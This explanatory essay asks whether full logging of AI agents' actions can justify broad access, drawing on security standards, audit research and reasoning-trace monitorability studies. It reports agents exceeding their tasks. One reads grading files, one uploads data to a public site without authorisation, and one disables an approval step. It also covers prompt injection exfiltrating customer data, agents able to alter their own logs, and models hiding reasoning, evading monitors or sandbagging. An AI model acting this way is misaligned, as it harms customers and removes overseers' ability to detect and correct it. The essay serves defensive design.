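# Can complete logging of AI agents' actions justify giving them broad access?

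## What would it mean for logs to replace limits on access?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, move money, change code and clean up databases, and must first decide what each agent can access. The traditional rule in computer security is to grant only the access the work needs. Organisations often instead give an agent roughly the access that an employee in the same job would have, keep a full record of what it does, and rely on that record to keep the access safe.

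Suppose an online retailer gives an agent an employee-style role in its operations department. The agent can read customer records, issue refunds, email customers and run scripts on the production database, which is the live database the shop depends on. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, refunds $40 and sends an apology. Each of these steps is a tool call, a request to a program, database or service, with arguments (such as the order number and the amount) and a result. Before acting or answering, the model also writes a reasoning trace, which is text where it works out what to do, for instance by noting that the order is still within the returns period. The retailer stores the tool calls and their results in an action log, and may or may not keep the reasoning traces with them.

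The complaint about the lamp required one customer record, one refund and one email, but the agent's role lets it open any customer's record, refund any order and run any script at any time. Here, "broad access" means standing permissions like these, which cover everything a role might need, whatever the present task. Least privilege is the opposite rule, that a user or program should hold only the permissions its job needs. Under that rule, the agent might open only the record attached to the complaint, refund no more than the price of the order, and run no scripts. If another task needed a script, the work would have to wait until somebody granted permission, and such delays are a large part of why people are tempted to give broad access.

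When nothing goes wrong, the two designs produce the same refund and the same apology. The outcomes differ when the agent misreads an instruction and tries to delete live orders, or when it meets a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose a message to the shop contains an injection that makes the agent email customer records to a stranger. With narrow permissions, the agent could send at most one record. With broad permissions, it could send them all in batches, and the action log would accurately record every batch.

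Those entries protect nobody until somebody reads them. A monitor, a program or model that reads the action log and raises alerts, might catch the emails within minutes, or a person might find them in an after-the-fact audit, a review of the log once the actions have taken effect. The exposure window is the time from the start of a harmful action until someone detects and stops it. If the first batch leaves at 02:10, the monitor raises an alert at 02:15, and an engineer arrives at 09:00 and cuts off the agent's credentials, the window is six hours and fifty minutes, even though the alert came after five minutes.

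The retailer could instead put the email behind a gate, which is a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. A fixed rule might block any message containing more than one customer's data. A second model might compare each script with the task that prompted it, or a manager might have to approve large refunds.

### Before the event and after it

Auditors and security engineers sort safeguards like these by when they act. Preventive controls keep an unwanted event from happening, detective controls find it after it has happened, and corrective controls repair the damage or the fault that led to it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules on such controls for federal agencies. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, last revised in 2025, timing is the main difference between prevention and detection. GAO adds that the effectiveness of detection "depends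 on timeliness of the corrective action", a condition that matters a good deal for logs.

Narrow permissions and gates are both preventive controls. A permission determines in advance whether the agent can take a whole class of actions, such as running scripts. A gate leaves that permission in place but checks each case individually, such as whether the agent may run a particular script on a particular occasion. The action log is on the detective side, although it supplies only the evidence, and a monitor or an auditor does the detecting. Reversing a refund, restoring the database from a backup and revoking credentials are corrective steps, and the log helps with those too because it lists what somebody has to undo. Replacing limits with logs therefore moves most of the retailer's protection from before the event to after it.

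GAO allows for something similar. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and work well against fraud and improper payments. But it recognizes "rare situations" in which prevention would address a risk better but managers cannot put it in place. Managers should then make detection stronger and faster, and may also need to speed up their wider monitoring. GAO was writing about public money rather than software agents, but the principle is worth keeping. Detection may replace prevention where prevention isn't possible, but it then has to be faster.

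### Compromise recording

The idea that a good record could replace a barrier is at least half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason given is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. The paper also gives a second reason, which people tend to leave out when they argue for logs over limits or the reverse. When someone suspects that a privilege has been misused, there are fewer programs to audit if fewer hold it. Narrow access therefore makes the log easier to use. If only two programs at the retailer can delete orders, an investigator who finds orders missing can start with those two.

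"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline that lets its reservation clerks make and cancel bookings but might not let them print a flight's passenger list. If the police ask for the list, a clerk without that permission has to pass the request to the right level of management, where someone can review it. The paper's glossary calls this kind of arrangement a "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access, "thereby introducing an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

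After the eight principles, Saltzer and Schroeder add two that analysts of physical security had suggested and that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One is compromise recording. They write that people sometimes suggest that a mechanism that reliably records a loss of information could serve "in place of more elaborate mechanisms that completely prevent loss". Their first example is a tactical plan. If commanders know that the other side has seen the plan, they may be able to draw up a different one, making the stolen copy worthless. Their second example is a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next legitimate user will notice.

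Logs can replace limits on access only if people can detect misuse and then do something useful about it. The padlock story illustrates the first requirement, and the story of the plan illustrates the second. If the cabinet showed no sign of the break-in, nobody would know to change the plan, and if it held something irreplaceable, discovering the theft would not make up for the loss. The shop can often recover a refund that its agent issued by mistake, but it cannot undo a leak of its customers' home addresses.

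Saltzer and Schroeder explained that computer designers rarely relied on compromise recording because "it is difficult to guarantee discovery once security is broken". Reading a file usually does no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any logical damage, as well as any records of tampering stored in the system. But many systems already recorded when each file was last used, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought this record might help expose unauthorised use, provided that nobody could tamper with it and that it reached the file's owner.

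The worry about tampering is probably more dated than the rest, because a company can now send its logs to a separate machine where the agent has no permission to write. The worry about discovery is harder to solve with engineering, since someone still has to read a perfectly preserved entry and recognise the harm. Agents make that recognition more difficult, as Saltzer and Schroeder partly anticipated in 1975 when they warned that the "intruder" in a shared system may be one of its legitimate users. When the retailer's agent emails customer records to a stranger, it uses permissions it really holds, and the log entry may look much like the one for an apology about a lamp.

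Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that compromise recording, which its first critics had doubted, had become essential to secure systems under the names event logging and auditing. This gives some support to relying on logs, but Smith also lists least privilege among the principles that "still thrive", so the field adopted logging and kept limits as well. Complete mediation, the 1975 principle that a system should check every access for authority, did fade. Smith attributes this to modern networks, where firewalls, filters and antivirus products each make part of the decision and no single point has enough information to make all of it. A system meant to check everything an AI agent does may face the same problem.

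### What a substitute has to provide

At the retailer, the log would serve as what security standards call a compensating control, a safeguard that an organisation accepts in place of a required one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for federal systems, and lets organisations replace some of those controls. Its glossary defines compensating controls as replacements that provide "equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization".

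NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out the procedure for replacing a baseline control with a substitute, called a compensating control. Organisations often do this when the baseline control is technically infeasible, costs too much for what it achieves, or gets in the way of their work. They should choose the substitute from NIST's own catalogue and look elsewhere only if nothing there is suitable. They have to explain how it satisfies the requirement and why they could not implement the original, and then assess and accept the risk of the substitution. NIST adds in a footnote that compensating controls are not a way to avoid complying with requirements.

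The retailer's best precedent is another NIST footnote, which allows a small organisation to use "more frequent auditing" in place of separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive task between people so that no one person controls all of it. Here NIST accepts a detective control in place of a preventive one. But a firm of four people may need the exception because it doesn't have enough staff to split the task. That reason doesn't apply to a retailer that could write a narrower role for its agent but would rather not.

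If the retailer takes cards, it must also meet stricter rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security requirements for businesses that handle payment card data. A business may consider a substitute, called a compensating control, only if "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" keep it from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must "meet the intent and rigor of the original PCI DSS requirement" and "provide a similar level of defense", enough to offset the risk behind the original requirement. It must go "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard. It must also "address the additional risk imposed by not adhering" to the original requirement, and do so "currently and in the future", so a business cannot use a new control to excuse a task it skipped two quarters ago.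 An assessor rechecks these conditions every year.

"Above and beyond" is the least obvious of these, and the council explains it with passwords. Businesses must encrypt administrators' passwords when they send them over a network. A business that doesn't cannot compensate with complex passwords and lockouts after failed attempts, because those measures don't protect against someone who intercepts a password in transit, and they were already required. In the council's example of an acceptable substitute, a vendor has not yet released a fix for a flaw. The business could divide up its internal network, restrict the vulnerable connection to the devices that need it, and monitor all traffic to it. Monitoring counts in that example, in combination with two measures that narrow access.

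The council also restricts who may use compensating controls. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, restates that they are for a business that cannot meet a requirement because of a legitimate constraint. A business that merely chooses to do things differently must use the "customized approach" instead and show, through its own risk analysis and testing, that its design achieves the requirement's stated objective. O'Connor and Bloomfield write in *All About INFI*, a set of slides from the council, that business convenience is not a constraint and poor planning is not a valid reason. NIST is less strict and accepts cost-effectiveness as a ground. A retailer that gives its agent broad access because narrow roles would take weeks to design might therefore have a case under NIST's rules, but would struggle to make one under PCI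 DSS.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are guidance rather than binding rules, recommend both limits and logs for AI systems. They advise businesses not to give an AI system access it does not need, because extra access increases the potential impact when something goes wrong. They also advise businesses to log and monitor what the system does, including its prompts and reasoning where possible, so that an individual person can answer for it. They recommend that security teams treat the system as a potential "malicious insider" when they rehearse for incidents. The council offers no measurements to support combining limits with logs, and a retailer with an unusually good log might reasonably ask whether it still needs both.

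The answer depends on whether an action log, together with the people and monitors that read it, gives protection comparable to the limits it would replace. The retailer also has to decide which of its agent's actions need only a log entry and which need a gate, since looking up an order and running a script on the live database carry very different risks.

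## How much of what an agent does can be recorded?

When a retailer's AI agent refunds $40 for a broken lamp, the refund can leave a record in four places. The retailer can save all the text that goes into and comes out of the model. It can send every tool call through a gateway, a program that logs each call and passes it to the right service. It can also record what the agent's programs do on the computer where they run. The payment service that returns the money keeps its own log, whatever the retailer does.

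### Four records of one refund

| Layer | What it holds about the refund | What an employer has for a human clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Model input and output | The customer's message, the order details, the retailer's instructions, and the text in which the model asks for a $40 refund | Nothing comparable, though a screen recording would show part of what the clerk could read |
| Gateway | The refund tool's name, the order number, the amount, the result and the time | A similar entry from the shop's order software |
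| Operating system | The programs that ran, the files they opened, and a connection to the payment service | A similar entry from software on the clerk's computer |
| Payment service | The account that asked for the refund, the amount, the time, and whether the money moved | The same entry, under whichever account the clerk used |

The saved model text contains everything that was in the model's context when it requested the refund. An investigator can check whether the returns policy was there, or whether the customer's message contained an injection. But the text ends with the request. If the gateway then refuses the call, or the payment service is down, this layer doesn't show it until a result goes back to the model. Part of the text may also be unreadable. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that some model providers encrypt the reasoning trace they return,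 so their customers can see the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

The gateway's record is what people usually mean by an action log. It shows what the agent asked for and what came back, but not why, so reviewers have to infer the agent's intent from its effects. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes to address this problem for coding agents by changing the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. The harness won't run a command until the model declares the type of action, and afterwards it compares the declaration with what the command did. At the retailer, the declaration might be "refund for damaged goods". A reviewer could check that against the order, although it would still be the model's own account.

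The gateway also records a tool call as a single event, however much happens inside it. Bühler and colleagues ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded their system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact another machine. In one task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. Its own log listed one action that looked up titles in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. The system call record showed that this action connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

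That was harmless, but a single log line can also hide harmful actions. Bühler and colleagues also built an example with a malicious script. The agent's log listed one command that finished successfully, while the system calls showed a program opening a private key and then contacting an outside server. The retailer has the same problem when its agent runs a script on the live database. The action log may contain just the script's name and the word "success", and only the database's own log, if it is switched on, will show which orders the script deleted.

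A good result also doesn't show what the agent did to get it. Bühler and colleagues ran agents on 77 tasks, three times each, with three different models. They inspected the tasks on which all three runs had passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading.

The operating system's record, by contrast, is detailed but shows little about what the agent's actions mean. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a monitor with only system calls can't distinguish an agent writing an ordinary data-analysis script from a hijacked one writing malicious code. For the refund, this record would show a connection to the payment service at 10:02 but not whether the amount was $40 or $4,000, because the contents of the connection are encrypted. Some details can also be missing. Bühler and colleagues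 leave out most operations on files that are already open, so their record shows that a program opened a customer file but not how much it read.

Zheng and colleagues tried to join the two kinds of record. Their program captures the text passing between agent and model and the system calls that follow. To link them, it works out which program started which, looks for system calls within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and searches those calls for file names or web addresses from the reply. In one test, an instruction planted on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server, and the program merged 521 events into 37 that traced the incident from start to finish. Recording slowed three coding jobs by 2.9% on average, so computing time isn't much of an obstacle to keeping both kinds of record.

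The payment service's log is the best evidence that the money moved, and the agent cannot edit it. But the log contains nothing about the lamp, and if the agent shares an account with the night shift, the log won't show which of them issued the refund.

The retailer can keep a fuller record of its agent than of any clerk, because no employer can save everything a clerk read, heard and considered before issuing a refund. But a manager can ask the clerk about the refund the next morning, and the clerk may remember a phone call that no system recorded.

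### Five conditions for an audit

Suppose a customer complains that the apology email contained somebody else's address. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on such a complaint. They divide the verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on its own condition.

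*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues measure it with two fractions, coverage and fidelity, because a log can omit whole events or details about them. Suppose an agent takes four steps that matter: it opens the customer's record, looks up the order, issues the refund and sends the email. A log that lists all four has a coverage of 4/4. If reconstructing a step takes five fields (the tool, the arguments, the result, the time and the caller) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, its fidelity is 2/5. The auditor can see every action but can't find out whose address was in the email.

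*Lifecycle coverage* concerns what surrounds the actions, such as retries, approvals and handovers. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the block. Its measures are the share of phases that the log covers and the total amount it misses, because a log covering nine phases in ten may have lost one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a log contains no retry because the agent didn't retry or because nobody recorded it. This may take explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

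*Policy checkability* means an auditor can tell from the record whether the agent followed a given rule. *Responsibility attribution* means an auditor can trace an action back through every link, from the service that carried it out to the person who first asked for it. *Evidence integrity* means nobody could have changed the record unnoticed. The other conditions all depend on integrity, because a detailed entry is of little use if somebody may have rewritten it.

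An organisation sets a minimum for each condition, and a piece of work counts as auditable if its record meets them all. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set these minimums, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. They also argue only informally that the five conditions are sufficient. For now, the list is more useful for finding what a log lacks than for certifying that it is good enough.

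### The missing approval field

Suppose a manager must approve any refund over $100 before the agent issues it. Checking the record can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about when the record is insufficient.

Checking the rule requires the amount, the approval and the times of both. These fields can come from log entries about any step relevant to the rule, including the approval step as well as the refund. If *F* is the set of required fields and *F̂(s)* is the set of fields recoverable from the log about step *s*, the rule is decidable only if *F* ⊆ ⋃ *F̂(s)*, where the union runs over all the relevant steps. The rule is therefore undecidable if no entry holds an approval field.

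The proof takes a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. It matters because a log's format limits what it can record. If the retailer's format has no place for approvals, ten million more entries still won't record one. An auditor then can't use the log to check any rule that depends on approval, whether it concerns large refunds, scripts on the live database or bulk emails. If three of the retailer's ten rules depend on approval, the auditor can check at most seven.

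An auditor would accept slightly less than the formal definition requires. The lamp refund was $40, so the amount alone shows that the approval rule didn't apply. An approval missing from the log might also turn up elsewhere, perhaps in a manager's email. But the rule covers refunds over $100, and a log should save the auditor from searching managers' inboxes for each of those.

When an agent needs a manager's approval to issue a refund, a useful log entry comes from the approval system and records the manager's identity, the time, and the exact tool call that the manager saw. A field that only says "Approved: yes" doesn't show that the manager approved the refund before the agent issued it, or that the manager approved this amount and not a smaller one. If the agent fills in the field itself, it shows hardly anything.

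Developers can easily leave gaps in what an agent's software records. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined the code of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files. Seventeen files dealt with human approval, but only one was in the module built for it. The framework had a structured event reporter, but 68 files bypassed it by writing log messages directly. It had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. This is a single, fast-growing project, so it illustrates how gaps arise but doesn't show how common they are.

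### Keeping the record intact

Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without being detected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 links them in a hash chain. At level 3, the recorder digitally signs entries or batches, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the retailer's systems.

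A hash function turns text of any length into a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too. Suppose a log has three entries, with invented codes much shorter than real ones:

1. "10:01, looked up order 5512." The recorder hashes this text and stores the code 4f2.
2. "10:02, refunded $400." The recorder hashes this text together with 4f2 and stores 9b7.
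3. "10:03, emailed the customer." The recorder hashes this text together with 9b7 and stores c03.

Someone who wants the refund to look smaller changes $400 to $40. An auditor then recomputes the codes from the top. Entry 1 still gives 4f2, but entry 2 gives, say, d18, which doesn't match the stored 9b7. The forger could replace 9b7 with d18, but then entry 3 would no longer give c03, because the recorder made c03 from 9b7. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every code from the altered entry to the end of the log.

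Anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild it this way. Detecting a rebuild requires someone outside the system to already hold a copy of the latest code, c03, which the rebuilt log won't reproduce. The copy also reveals when the log's final entries are missing, because the shortened chain would otherwise look consistent.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a recorder called PunkGo on the assumption that nobody should trust the agent. A separate trusted program records each action that passes through it. PunkGo arranges its hashes in a tree, which makes it quicker to prove that an entry belongs to the log. With 10,000 entries, the proof takes fourteen hashes (448 bytes), whereas with a simple chain the auditor would have to work through the earlier entries. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could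 stop the program, alter the stored data and rebuild the tree. Defending against that would take trusted hardware and a copy of the tree's top hash held elsewhere, which PunkGo doesn't yet have.

Many agents in everyday use have much weaker protection. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that coding agents write their own audit records to files that their tools can modify, whereas in an operating system the protected core writes the audit trail. Such an agent could destroy evidence by mistake, because of a prompt injection or on purpose, and an investigator wouldn't know which entries to doubt. Broad access adds to the danger, because permission to run any script on a server may well include access to the folder that holds the logs. The retailer should run the recorder under an account the agent can't use, and keep the stored entries and the signing key where the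 agent can't reach them.

The retailer also has to sign the log from the start. Nian and colleagues note that signing a log later cannot verify its earlier history. For example, a signature added on Friday cannot show whether anyone altered Monday's entries before then. Even an intact chain may be incomplete, because a refund that never reached the recorder does not break the chain.

### What falls between the records

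An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of a task. The retailer's agent might have one sub-agent look up the order and another issue the refund. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain how this can leave gaps in the record. Each sub-agent presents a valid credential, so each call passes its checks, but any handover can lose the link to the original complaint or to the employee responsible for the work. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

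Surapani and colleagues propose that every log entry include the original task, the chain of delegation at that moment, the permissions in force and the result of any policy check, along with the call's inputs and outputs. Sub-agents could also sign each handover. But a signature proves only which key passed on the authority, not that an employee who told the agent to "sort out this complaint" intended a $400 refund.

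The retailer's records also stop where other companies' systems begin. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent that had already retrieved the correct data uploaded it without authorisation to a public text-sharing site so that its browser tool would have a web address to cite. A company's own log can record such an upload, but only the site's records could show who read the page afterwards. A payment service is easier to deal with because the retailer can ask it for records. Even then, matching the two logs reliably requires a shared reference number and synchronised clocks.

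Retries can cost money that the log doesn't show. If a payment service issues a $40 refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may receive an error and try again. A log that keeps only successful calls would then show one $40 refund, although the customer had received $80.

Nian and colleagues offer some evidence of how widespread such problems might be, though it is easy to misread. They report scanning six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with their own group's tool for finding security flaws in code. The scanner produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

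The scan measures security, which doesn't establish whether a tool keeps logs. A tool that runs unchecked commands may still log every one of them. Nian and colleagues call the 617 findings proxy evidence, reasoning that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That inference is plausible but indirect. Only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the group used a later version of the program to scan another system, the OpenClaw assistant, automatic sorting set aside 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. The 617 findings are a reason to worry about these projects' security, but they don't show how many of the projects keep adequate logs.

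### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the finished text survives, for instance when someone pastes it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still work out which agent wrote which part. In the paper's method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the model's choice of words. Over a longer passage, these shifts form a statistical pattern, and an auditor who holds all the keys can find which agent's pattern fits best at each point in the text. With four to six agents, this assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The shifts made no significant difference to accuracy on two reasoning tests.

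They also used the recovered names to look for the agent that had caused a failure. When they removed the agents' names from the transcripts, three existing search methods found the agent at fault in 0% to 4.2% of cases. With the hidden patterns, the same methods found it in 21.5% to 24.5%. Even with the names intact, the methods found it in only 33% to 54% of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in interpreting even a good record.

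The method needs cooperative agents with keys installed beforehand, and heavy rewriting degrades the pattern. More importantly for the retailer, it identifies only who wrote a text, so it might show which sub-agent wrote the apology but not how much money another one refunded or whether a manager approved the refund. Nian, Yuan and colleagues, who discuss the same experiments, conclude that recovery is no substitute for good logging.

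### The log as a second copy of the data

If the retailer keeps every layer, its log will hold customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps passwords that appeared in a script's output. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log becomes a high-value target. Broad access makes this worse, because an agent that can open any customer's record may, over time, copy much of the customer database into its log. Anyone who can read the whole log, including the engineers and monitors whose job is to keep the agent safe, can then see most of what the agent has read.

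The law can limit logging as well as require it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle of data minimisation in laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems and, Zhang notes, sets a minimum retention period of six months. An agent that refunds lamps may well fall outside the high-risk category, but the retailer still has to decide how much to keep and for how long.

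One option is to remove personal data from the log, but this can create the same problem as the missing approval field. If the recorder blanks out the body of every email, for example, an auditor can no longer check a rule that no message may contain more than one customer's data. The recorder could count the customers mentioned in each message before discarding the text. That works for rules that someone thought of in advance, but investigators often need to use a log to answer questions that nobody anticipated.

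The retailer could also keep personal data in a separate encrypted store and put only a hash of it in the chained log, so that deleting a customer's details wouldn't break the chain. It would have to mix a secret random value into each hash, because otherwise someone could identify an address by hashing every address in town. Surapani and colleagues also suggest restricting who can read the log and for what purpose. Nian, Yuan and colleagues consider several such measures plausible, but they haven't established which ones would leave enough detail for an audit.

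## What do recorded reasoning traces add?

The retailer can't record a clerk's thoughts, but it could store its agent's reasoning traces beside the tool calls. If the agent refunded $400 for a $40 lamp, an investigator could read the trace from just before the refund. This is probably the best argument that logging could be more useful with agents than with people.

The argument works only if the retailer receives the reasoning trace and the trace reflects what drove the agent's behaviour. Even then, the trace may add little to what the tool calls already show.

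### What customers receive

A retailer that rents its model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google doesn't get the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns it. By default, newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which customers send back so that the model can continue from it. Customers can ask for a readable summary, written by a different model, to fill the empty field. OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's, which covers its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describe much the same arrangement, with summaries only for customers who turn them on.

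According to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full reasoning, while the later Claude 4 models return summaries instead. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse.

A retailer that keeps the default settings therefore stores empty reasoning fields. Turning on summaries helps, but the auditor then reads one model's account of another model's reasoning and can't check what it left out. The bill shows roughly how much is missing, because all three providers charge for the full reasoning. If the agent used 6,000 tokens of reasoning on the $400 refund and the summary is 150 words, the auditor can tell that most of the reasoning is missing, but not whether the missing part mentioned the amount.

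Newer Claude models can also write short progress notes between tool calls for whoever is watching the agent. When reasoning summaries are on, these notes look the same as the summaries. An auditor who reads "I've checked the order and will now issue the refund" can't tell whether it summarizes the model's reasoning or is a progress note.

Sometimes the API returns no reasoning summary. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reports that one summary setting began returning nothing. A reply in an older thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, says such omissions are expected under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. Agents depend on tools, so a retailer should check that it is receiving summaries before it relies on them.

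The retailer could get full traces by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning, according to a participant in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Otherwise the provider keeps the fullest record. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, says that OpenAI monitors all the tool-using work customers do with Astra, using a monitor that reads both traces and actions. A retailer whose monitor reads only summaries shouldn't assume that its monitor will do as well as OpenAI's. Even professional evaluators can lack access to traces. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, couldn't see those of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 recognised a test.

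### Whether a trace gives the real reason

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether traces reveal what influenced an answer by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its reasoning. Also in 2025, Korbak and colleagues from many organisations argued that monitoring traces was valuable but that developers could easily lose the ability to do it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites that argument and adds that a better monitor can't make up for a trace that leaves out what influenced the decision.

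Researchers now often ask how well a monitor that reads the trace can predict something about the model's behaviour, which they call monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts tests of monitorability by what the monitor has to predict. "Chain of thought", or CoT, is the common name for a reasoning trace. At the retailer, the monitor might have to work out why the agent refunded $400, which steps it took (such as whether it considered the returns policy), or something about the result, such as whether the apology email will falsely promise a replacement lamp.

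*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six such tests on 12 models, with a monitor that saw the trace but not the final answer. In one test, the researchers ran questions with and without an outside influence, measured how the influence changed the model's behaviour, and checked whether the monitor could find it in the trace. In another, the monitor had to name the theorems a model applied. In a third, it had to predict whether a model would admit that information was missing or misleadingly claim to have finished.

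Even under these conditions, it is hard to establish that something influenced the model, because the model might have done the same thing without it, as *Learning to Be Monitored* points out. Suppose a customer writes that other shops always refund double, and the retailer runs the case 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. The agent overpays 30 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. The sentence probably accounts for about 10 of the 30 overpayments, but nobody can tell which 10. If the trace of one overpayment doesn't mention the sentence, the model may have left out the real reason, or the sentence may have had nothing to do with that overpayment.

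OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from its earlier models to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, meaning that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The decline also affects monitors that read both traces and actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to.

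In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra doesn't misbehave more, but the low count is less reassuring because Astra has become harder to monitor.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their traces. Researchers measure this by telling a model how to write its reasoning and checking whether it complies. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. Forkast, a news site, reports that the score on this kind of test then rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A high score doesn't by itself make traces uninformative, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the task and the test. But a model that can write its reasoning as instructed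 may not write down the reasoning it actually uses. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing".

The cause of the rise in control is uncertain. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of recurrent depth, a design that passes the model's internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This may let the model do more work that never appears as text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause the rise, but it found that the rise correlates with a greater ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggested that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

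Anthropic's guide notes that Claude may skip its reasoning on simple requests, so a short task like the retailer's lamp refund may leave no reasoning trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports that monitoring can also fail on tasks too hard for the model to do without reasoning.

### What a trace adds to the tool calls

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines a trace's contribution, or uplift, as α_CoT − α_Prompt. Here α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the trace, and α_Prompt is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt.

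The retailer needs a slightly different comparison because it already has the tool calls. Suppose it wants to know which of 100 unusual refunds came from injections. In this invented example, a monitor might classify 60 correctly from the prompts alone and 85 with the traces as well, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If another monitor classifies 80 correctly from the prompts and tool calls, and 87 when it also has the traces, the traces improve accuracy by only 7 points over the action log.

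How much reasoning traces add depends on the kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI compared monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or both. It found that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor could flag highly destructive actions without the trace. In one flagged case from its coding simulation, for example, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks, and Astra enabled every available action for the helper and turned off the approval step. The tool calls alone would show that the helper had more access than the job required.

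The trace matters more when a harmful action looks like a mistake. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model does poorly at a piece of safety research, its actions may look the same whether it couldn't do the work or chose not to. Similarly, the tool call for the $400 refund has one zero too many, and only the trace might show whether the agent misread the price or followed an instruction in the customer's message.

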